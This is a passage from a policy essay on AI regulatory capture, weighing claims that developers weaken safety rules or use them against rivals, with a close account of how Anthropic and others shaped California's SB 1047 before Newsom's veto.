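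The resemblance between AI companies' methods and those of other industries is weaker evidence. Birhane and colleagues based their list partly on studies of tobacco, drug and oil companies, so they were likely to find similar patterns in AI. They did not code news about those industries for comparison, or about an industry that few people accuse of capturing its regulators. Most large industries lobby and hire former officials, and some of them still face strict rules.

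Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that theirs could be catastrophic. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that these warnings have served the industry too, by drawing attention away from proven harms and toward voluntary rules. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning from an open letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

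The sequence is suggestive, but independent scientists, including Bengio, signed the same letter. Von der Leyen may simply have believed it, and an official who took the warning seriously would also have had a reason to want binding rules. Margarida Silva of SOMO, quoted by TechCentral.ie, says AI companies are using the same tactics as oil and tobacco companies but have far more money to spend on lobbying.

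### Safety work as a substitute for law

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that a company's safety work can weaken regulation. Yew and Judge draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid an existing law and trying to change the law. End-to-end encryption can help a company avoid a law, since a messaging company that cannot read its users' messages cannot hand them over to the police when asked. Safety testing, they argue, can help a company change the law by persuading governments to rely on voluntary standards.

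Their main example is the "if-then" commitment, in which a company promises to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both work this way. The promise is only as reliable as the tests, so the companies present them as rigorous. Anthropic, for instance, describes its evaluations as "strong evidence" of what a model can do.

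When governments consider binding rules, however, the companies emphasise that the science is immature. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 response to a government request for comment. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that this immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The natural response is to fund more research, and the companies pay for some of it. As the research makes risk evaluations more credible, the voluntary commitments that rely on them look more adequate, and a binding law seems less urgent. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to burn.

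The two positions are compatible because a test can be good enough for a company to use and revise, but too unsettled to write into a statute. The argument becomes suspicious if a company keeps making it however much the tests improve. By June 2026, though, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing. That counts against the idea that Anthropic only wanted delay, although two more years without such a requirement were also convenient for the company.

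Yew and Judge argue that officials who judge a safety measure only by its stated purpose can miss its effect on regulation. They do not claim that the measures fail to protect anyone. They also leave the company's intentions open, so they describe how capture could happen without showing that it did. Better evidence would be a legislature dropping a requirement and citing a company's voluntary commitment as the reason. A company's response to a bill that would make its own practice compulsory would also be informative. If the company opposes the bill without identifying a real flaw, it is probably using the practice as a substitute for law.

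### Applying the three-step test

Carpenter and Moss's first step requires a clear account of the public interest. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. They broadly agreed that it should prevent harm, but differed over aims such as innovation and community empowerment. Birhane and colleagues cite surveys in which most people want stronger regulation, including a British one in which 72% said they would need it to feel comfortable with AI. Such surveys suggest that a lack of rules would be unpopular, but they can't show whether a particular exemption or threshold is too generous.

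The second step, showing that a rule moved toward what the industry wanted, is largely missing. The interviews record what informed people expected, and the news coding records what companies reportedly tried. Neither compares a rule with the one that would have existed without the companies' involvement, and the total of 249 counts failed and successful lobbying campaigns equally. Yew and Judge come closer with another example. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act. The final law exempted many open-source systems, but this does not show that Google's request was the cause.

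The evidence is stronger for part of the third step, because it includes many deliberate attempts to influence policy, but it does not show that those attempts changed policy. Birhane and colleagues accept this, describing their study as a source of hypotheses and not a measure of how much capture occurs. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as "an emergency", which goes further than their data support. Their best reason for acting before the proof is complete is that safeguards are harder to introduce once capture is well under way.

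Wei and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that accusing an industry of capture while the debate continues can backfire, and cite a study of Boston, where such accusations helped legitimise the deregulation of taxis and other cars for hire.

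## The case that developers seek rules that shut out rivals

Some investors, smaller developers and conservative commentators think the leading AI companies ask for safety rules because such rules keep competitors out. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. More accusations came in September, after Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together.

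### The critics and what they stand to gain

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the developers to stop pretending that antitrust law must give way "so you can form a cartel". If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host, quotes both remarks in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News. In August, Sacks had accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive even when its rules keep newcomers out.

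Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology startups, so he has a financial interest in light rules for young companies. He also helped shape the Trump administration's AI policy, which gives him a reason to defend it.

Joe Lonsdale co-founded the software company Palantir and runs the investment firm 8VC. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". His main complaint was that people close to the two companies fund outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. Lonsdale owns a stake in Anthropic, so he would profit from a barrier that protected the company. This makes his criticism somewhat more credible, although 8VC also backs other technology companies that strict rules could burden.

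Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, connects Aidan Gomez to the same dispute. Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. He has a direct commercial interest in avoiding costly rules, but he is well placed to know what they would cost a company like his.

Erickson, who has no obvious commercial stake, makes the most detailed argument. He notes that Amodei, in his September essay, calls for outside audits but never mentions product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product causes. An audit costs a startup about as much as it costs a large company, whereas liability grows with the harm and would cost Anthropic more. The contrast is fair, but leaving liability out of an essay is weak evidence of a plan to shut out rivals. Liability can also be hard on small companies, since a large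 judgment that Anthropic could easily pay could bankrupt a startup.

### Raising rivals' costs

Erickson's argument is an example of raising rivals' costs, a strategy that the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. The competitors then charge higher prices, improve their products more slowly or leave the market, and some of their customers move to the company. The company gains if its profit from those customers exceeds its own cost of compliance. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the company to sell at a loss.

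Suppose a law requires developers with annual revenue of at least $100 million to pay for auditors, safety reports and compliance staff. Suppose also that this costs each of them $10 million a year, regardless of size.

| Company's annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |
| $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| $50 million (exempt) | $0 | 0% |

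Relative to revenue, the $10 million cost is 100 times heavier for the company with $500 million in revenue than for the leader. If the smaller company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the cost equals a fifth of that profit. If the leader keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it recovers its $10 million once the law brings it $25 million in new sales, which is only 0.05% of its revenue.

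But the audit costs little compared with a frontier developer's other expenses. If training a model costs $1 billion, the law adds 1%, and a company that can raise the billion can probably raise another $10 million. The price of computing power would keep out many more rivals than the audit. A rule that delayed releases for months could matter more, because a smaller company may run out of money while it waits.

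### Who an exemption helps

Without the exemption, the $50 million company in the example would pay 20% of its revenue. The exemption removes the worst of that burden, which makes the critics' charge much weaker. Legislators have used such exemptions. For example, California's 2025 transparency law applies its heaviest duties only to developers above a revenue threshold.

Erickson warns that if Congress ties federal approval to model size, Anthropic will win approval and startups will not. But a size threshold would normally exempt startups' smaller models. The warning applies to startups that train very large models, which they can do only after raising a great deal of money.

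Mid-sized companies have a better complaint. In the example, a company that grows just past $100 million in revenue must start spending about $10 million a year on compliance, or 10% of its revenue. If its profit before compliance is 20% of revenue, its annual profit falls from $20 million to $10 million, and it needs $150 million in revenue to earn $20 million again. It may decide to stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger company. The leading company might welcome the exemption, since startups below the threshold are not yet a threat and companies just above it could become one. Legislators can reduce this jump in costs by phasing duties in as revenue grows.

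For developers that publish their models' weights, what a rule requires matters more than how much compliance costs. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use a model, block some of them and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. As Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains, these safeguards do not work on a model that anyone can download, and users can cheaply undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A law that required developers to monitor use or withdraw a model would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights.

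Erickson names Meta, with its open models, as the competitor most exposed to Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals. Meta could easily afford an audit. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the most of any Big Tech company. But money would not enable Meta to comply with a duty to recall weights that people had already copied.

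The same difference is also a reason to regulate open weights more strictly. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it matters a great deal whether the developer can withdraw it. So harm to open-weight developers is poor evidence that their competitors designed the rule to hurt them. A developer with private weights would look more suspicious if it demanded such a duty for models that outside experts considered harmless.

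### The request for an antitrust waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge others by a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts may treat an agreement between AI companies to hold back new models as automatically illegal, because it could look like a cartel cutting its output.

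In the September essay, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations and said government mediation would help.

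Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Two days after the essay, Altman said the company would go ahead without waiting for new laws or special treatment under antitrust rules. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

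On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now known. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct. Stan notes that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

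The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, plaintiffs will be able to use a company's request for government permission as evidence against it.

The lawsuit concerns harm to customers, and it does not fit well with the claim that the leaders want to shut out rivals. If four leading companies improve their models more slowly, everyone outside the agreement gets time to catch up. The agreement would protect the leaders only if something slowed the outsiders too. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, so Sacks's fear of a cartel backed by regulation is coherent. Assessing it would require knowing which companies the binding rules would cover and how much the rules would slow them.

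### The Banks–Schiff bill

Legislators were working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. In June, Representative Bob Latta drafted one as an amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

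The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance on specified dangers, including foreign theft of models, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such risks. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI without the Justice Department's approval, as long as they first sent the department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

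A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

Two provisions give smaller rivals some reason to worry. The bill's exemption for sharing information explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up a market and boycotts, but its exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI does not. If two leading developers agreed to deny a smaller one access to their models on safety grounds, they would still have to prove their motive, but the smaller developer could not point to an explicit ban on boycotts. The bill would also keep the companies' notices from the public, so a rival might never learn of an agreement that hurt it.

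Just Security published the fullest defence of the bill, written by people whose organisation had advised its sponsors. They write that company lawyers are unwilling to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, and that official reviews often take months. They add that the exemption would also help smaller developers. The Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some information, has no startup members.

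Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Forum's executive director testified that distillation had helped narrow the US lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6. Antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter the practice. Stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models would protect both national security and the leading developers' sales, so a court would struggle to decide whether companies had acted for security alone.

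Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), lists Google among the bill's supporters, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What the critics would do instead

Some critics want safety rules but object to AI companies designing them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects both Trump's view that no regulation is needed and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

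The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others proposed a fuller alternative in a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They want the government to set binding standards, independent auditors to examine models, and states to remain free to go further than Congress. If the government decided how much testing a model needed before release, companies would have less need to agree on it among themselves.

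The two approaches are compatible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter and endorsed the Banks–Schiff bill. But a binding standard would apply to companies that never joined a private agreement, so a well-designed exemption for smaller developers becomes more important.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers on whether safety agreements need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to make AI safe, and preferred regulation in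 advance. At least one would accept an exemption.

Another respondent doubted that the law allows agencies to accept less competition in exchange for safety, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. An engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, and the Court rejected its argument that cheap work would endanger the public.

The Chamber named none of the experts and did not say how many had answered, so their answers are informed opinions and not a survey of the profession. Just Security points out that the experts' preferred solution, agency guidance, does not stop claims under state law or lawsuits by private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers' suit. An exemption limited to sharing information about threats would meet much of the need with little danger to smaller rivals. Agreements to delay models deserve more suspicion, and public notice would make them easier to challenge.

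### Why would the leaders oppose rules that help them?

Most of the largest developers have opposed binding safety rules, often through trade associations. They should have supported those rules if the rules protected them from rivals. The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried far more about weak rules than about rules aimed at competitors. This evidence is the best support for Amodei's view that critics misapply the idea of capture to AI.

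The reply works well against the claim that the whole industry wants an entry barrier, but less well against a claim about one company, because a rule can help Anthropic and hurt Meta. It also doesn't address what happens once some law looks unavoidable, when a company that would prefer no law may push for the version that burdens its rivals most. The industry's position has also changed. Mills reports that OpenAI called in September 2026 for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI.

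Anthropic's stance on exemptions for smaller companies would be better evidence of whether it wants to shut out rivals than its willingness to accept its own proposals, since a company can profit from raising rivals' costs even when it bears some of the cost itself. A developer that supports relief for smaller companies and a gradual increase in duties is giving up much of the advantage that critics say it wants. Opposing such relief without a safety reason would fit the critics' prediction.

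### How both charges can be true

Developers are accused both of weakening rules and of using rules against rivals. Both charges can easily be true of different companies. Meta, for example, might lobby against any duty that applies to open-weight models while a competitor that keeps its weights private lobbies for one. The charges contradict each other if both describe the whole industry.

A company can also weaken a bill's protections and use the same bill to burden smaller rivals. It might persuade the sponsor to require a published safety plan instead of a test that could block a release, then oppose an exemption for smaller developers. The public would get less protection, and smaller developers would still have to pay for the paperwork.

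A single rule can be both too weak to make AI much safer and expensive enough to shut out smaller rivals. An annual audit that checks only whether a company has filed the right documents might cost $10 million and prevent almost no harm. Making the audit stricter would address the objection that it is too weak, but could raise the cost for mid-sized companies. Exempting those companies would lower their costs, but a dangerous model built by one of them could then go untested.

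## California's SB 1047: what developers asked for and what happened

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make frontier developers guard against catastrophes. The bill is a good test of the three positions because several leading developers took sides in letters, and legislators rewrote it between the first letter and the final vote.

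### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

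The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer also had to test the model before release, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

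The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so a company that published its weights would not have had to recall them. The company would still have had to take reasonable care over copies and certain modified versions, and to plan for what other people might do to the model, requirements that were harder for Meta than the shutdown duty.

Each developer would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The attorney general could sue over any violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation, in addition to any damages. Employees could take their concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if their employer had broken no law. The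 bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### What each developer wanted

Meta and Google objected in June. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told Wiener that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In August another Meta manager called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported.

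Google's head of emerging technology policy, Alice Friend, wrote that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

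OpenAI sent its letter on 21 August, six days after the main amendments. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim but argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier AI because it affects national security. It said federal agencies already had expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that states would divide this expertise by competing for the same few specialists. OpenAI also predicted that engineers would leave California.

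Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since the letter objected to state bodies enforcing the bill but not to its protocols, tests or audits. That objection applies to any state law on catastrophic risk, so no amendment could have met it. Wiener also told Fortune (2024) that the threat to leave California was a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based.

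In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators adopted all of the company's amendments. It agreed that companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it mainly objected to the state deciding in advance what counted as safe. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that an agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong things.

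Anthropic proposed that companies decide what to put in their protocols and publish them. A company would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. This is expertise of the kind Amodei describes, though it also led Anthropic to propose a rule that would give it more freedom.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with all four, backed the bill on 26 August. In a post that Fortune (2024) quotes, he wrote that it was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill.

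Some insiders disagreed with their current or former employers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that year, told CalMatters in an article published by The Markup that the bill would have prevented or exposed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an OpenAI model without approval. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers signed a public statement supporting the bill.

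Insiders had also helped shape the bill. An Assembly committee strengthened its whistleblower protections in June, soon after more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for such protections. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. Legislators can therefore learn from a developer's insiders without negotiating with its management.

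### The August amendments

Wiener announced the main amendments on 15 August and said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares the earlier provisions, mostly as Anthropic described them in July, with Anthropic's requests and the final text.

| Provision | Earlier text | Anthropic's request | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division issues guidance and accredits auditors | Abolish it; let an existing agency raise the compute threshold | No division; Government Operations Agency issues guidance and binding audit rules, which a Board of Frontier Models must approve | Slightly weaker, no clearer |
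| Penalties | Possible even if no harm has occurred | Before harm, only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Main penalty requires harm or an imminent threat; court orders possible for any violation | Weaker |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | After a catastrophe, protocol quality helps to decide whether the company took "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care" throughout, with protocol quality as one factor | Both |
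| False statements to the state | Perjury | No criminal penalties | Civil penalties only | Both |
| Fine-tuned models | Threshold that Anthropic found unpredictable | $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Clearer |
| Model weights | Deletion as a possible remedy | Secure storage of a few copies instead | No mention of either; courts may order any appropriate relief | Slightly weaker, less clear |
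| Prices | Uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Delete | No such clause | Weaker protection for small customers |
| Cloud customers | Cloud companies must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Delete | Same duty | Neither |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Neither |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection that includes contractors' staff | Only direct employees, on false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broad protection that includes contractors' staff | Neither |

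The change to penalties mattered most. Under the earlier text, the state could have fined a company for a careless protocol before anyone got hurt. Under the final text, the attorney general could only seek a court order in such cases, unless the danger was imminent. Zeff (2024) concluded in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that California would have less power to hold developers to account.

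To justify this change, Anthropic argued that the threat of liability would make companies look for whatever precautions work, while regulators might enforce the wrong ones. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a model caused $50 billion of damage and its developer was worth $5 billion, the developer would bear at most a tenth of the loss, and so would have too little reason to prevent it. Liability therefore deters least for the largest disasters, which were the reason for the bill. Anthropic's July proposal kept penalties for companies that published no protocol or lied about one, so the final text may have been weaker on that point than what the company asked for.

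The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is easier to defend. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) notes that "reasonable care" is well established in common law, so courts would have had many earlier cases to guide them. Nobody knew how to give "reasonable assurance" about a frontier model, though the phrase sounds stricter. The final standard also went further than Anthropic wanted, because it applied before any catastrophe and came with the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

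On fine-tuning, legislators adopted Anthropic's proposed figure of $10 million but not its percentage of the original model's training cost. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, Anthropic's formula would have made someone else responsible for a modified version only once they had spent $100 million on it. The final text set the threshold at $10 million, provided they also used enough compute.

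Only the deleted pricing clause clearly relates to the accusation that developers want to shut out rivals. Uniform prices could have protected small companies that buy computing power or AI models from larger ones. Anthropic correctly called the clause irrelevant to catastrophic risk, and it also warned of unintended effects on the market. A critic could reasonably call the deletion a gain for large companies, although it removed a benefit for small ones rather than creating a new barrier.

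The bill also became stricter in one respect. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual audits from 2028, but the final text required them from 2026.

Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between its own version and the original. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain. It welcomed the published protocols and the incentive to improve them, but still had concerns about audits, court orders and the provisions that had not changed. The letter contained no request for Newsom to sign the bill.

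Other opponents were less impressed by the amendments. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, said they dealt only with "certain issues at the edges of the bill". House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the legislators for the changes but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. The table gives some support to Wald's complaint about whose objections legislators answered.

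### The votes and the veto

The Senate had approved the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Nine senators voted against the amended bill, up from one in May, even though it had become milder in most respects.

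Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September for three main reasons. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, without accounting for how people would use a model. Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

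Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument that California should leave national security risks to the federal government. He wrote "I disagree" to those who held this view, and added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The second reason is closer to what the industry had said. In August NetChoice (2024) and other groups had asked for a veto because the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Newsom's demand for evidence resembles Meta's complaint that nobody had yet agreed on suitable tests. He also preferred bills on "specific, known risks", and had signed more than a dozen of them in the previous 30 days. That preference resembles Google's view that SB 1047 missed the known harms.

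Newsom's first reason matches none of these arguments. Anthropic had praised the threshold for largely exempting smaller companies, and startups had complained that the bill would hurt them anyway. Newsom's reason would support a broader law. It was accurate, since the state could have changed the compute figure but not the $100 million minimum, and a dangerous model that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the law.

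Newsom's reasoning in some ways most resembled Anthropic's August letter. Anthropic had written that ways to reduce the risks were "in a state of rapid evolution" and that regulation should therefore be very adaptable. Newsom also described these methods as "rapidly evolving" and said that "adaptability is critical". Many people held this view in 2024, so the similarity does not show that Newsom's staff took it from Anthropic. Still, by sending him several pages of doubts along with its approval, Anthropic gave Newsom reasons to refuse to sign the bill.

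Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry".

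### Amodei's account and the supporters' account

Amodei gave a fuller account of Anthropic's role in the December 2026 post that 凤凰网 translated. He says the company expected a veto unless a large developer became neutral, and Anthropic, with about 500 employees, was too small to count. The big companies disliked SB 1047 far more than most legislation, and Amodei is fairly sure that the original version had no chance of becoming law.

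For several weeks Amodei worked on the bill for hours a day. He talked to other companies about their objections, wrote several alternative designs, discussed them with Wiener's team and drafted most of the July letter, which was sent under the name of Anthropic's state policy lead. Anthropic then tried to reduce the industry's opposition. Amodei thinks it almost succeeded, but the other companies found even the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic would not weaken it further. After sending the August letter, he phoned the governor to repeat the company's position. He also says an investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

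The post provoked new accusations of capture, collected in 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026). Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, described capture as a process in which chief executives first draft the laws that will regulate them, and regulators later get broad discretion. What Amodei did in 2024 fits the first step but not the later one, because Anthropic asked California to give its regulators less discretion.

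Supporters of the bill agree that Anthropic changed it, but they do not agree that it had been too strong. In his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Senator Scott Wiener called it a "light touch" measure that turned the largest companies' existing promises into law. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor, said it had been light-touch from the start. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin credited the amendments to conversations with academics and open-source developers as well as industry. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which backed the bill, Anthropic "dithered on an earlier version" before supporting it.

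Newsom's veto is weak support for Amodei's claim that the bill needed a large company's backing. Amodei predicted the veto, but he published the prediction two years after it happened. OpenAI, Google and Meta were all not neutral on the bill that reached Newsom, so nobody knows whether their neutrality would have saved it. Astral Codex Ten counts xAI as a supporter. If xAI was large enough to matter, then one large company's backing was not sufficient, but this is consistent with Amodei's claim that it was necessary.

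The supporters' explanation has a similar gap. If the bill really was light-touch, the companies' strong opposition needs explaining. Olle argues that they wanted to keep profiting from a lack of regulation. This fits OpenAI's position fairly well, since OpenAI did not object to the duties themselves in its letter. Meta's objection was more specific, because the bill would have made it answer for what other people did with its model weights.

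### How far the developers caused the outcome

There is good evidence that Anthropic changed the text. Its letter arrived about three weeks before the amendments, and Wiener credited the company by name. The bill also adopted a distinctive rule, much as Anthropic had described it, that the quality of a developer's protocol should help decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Other changes had several possible causes. A letter from the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders had already claimed that developers could go to prison, and Wiener had told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division.

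These changes partly reflected expertise and partly weakened the bill. The clearer threshold for fine-tuned models and the familiar legal standard probably improved it. Restricting penalties imposed before harm occurs weakened it, and the uncertainty that Anthropic described could have justified a simpler set of enforceable duties instead. Anthropic's influence was limited, since legislators refused three requests that would have benefited the company: slower incident reports, narrower whistleblower protection and no checks on cloud customers.

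The evidence about the veto is much weaker. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and Newsom vetoed it, as the theory of weakening capture would predict. But Newsom had warned against over-regulation at a public event in May, before any of the companies' letters described here. Eight Californian members of Congress urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill. The published letters can't show whether Newsom listened to these politicians, Li, the companies, startups or his own advisers. They also can't show whether private lobbying influenced him before May, or whether some of the politicians were repeating what companies had told them.

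The idea that leading developers wanted the bill as a barrier to rivals has the least support. According to Astral Codex Ten, many opponents called SB 1047 a Trojan horse for the big AI companies, but three of those companies then fought it. The bill exempted almost all startups and promised them cheaper computing power. Anthropic and Musk might still have hoped it would burden their competitors, but both would have had to comply with it too, and neither was then the market leader.

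A better test of Amodei's theory would be a milder bill from the same senator, sent to the same governor after a large developer had dropped its opposition. SB 53 roughly met those conditions in 2025.

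## State laws since SB 1047: what developers' support produced

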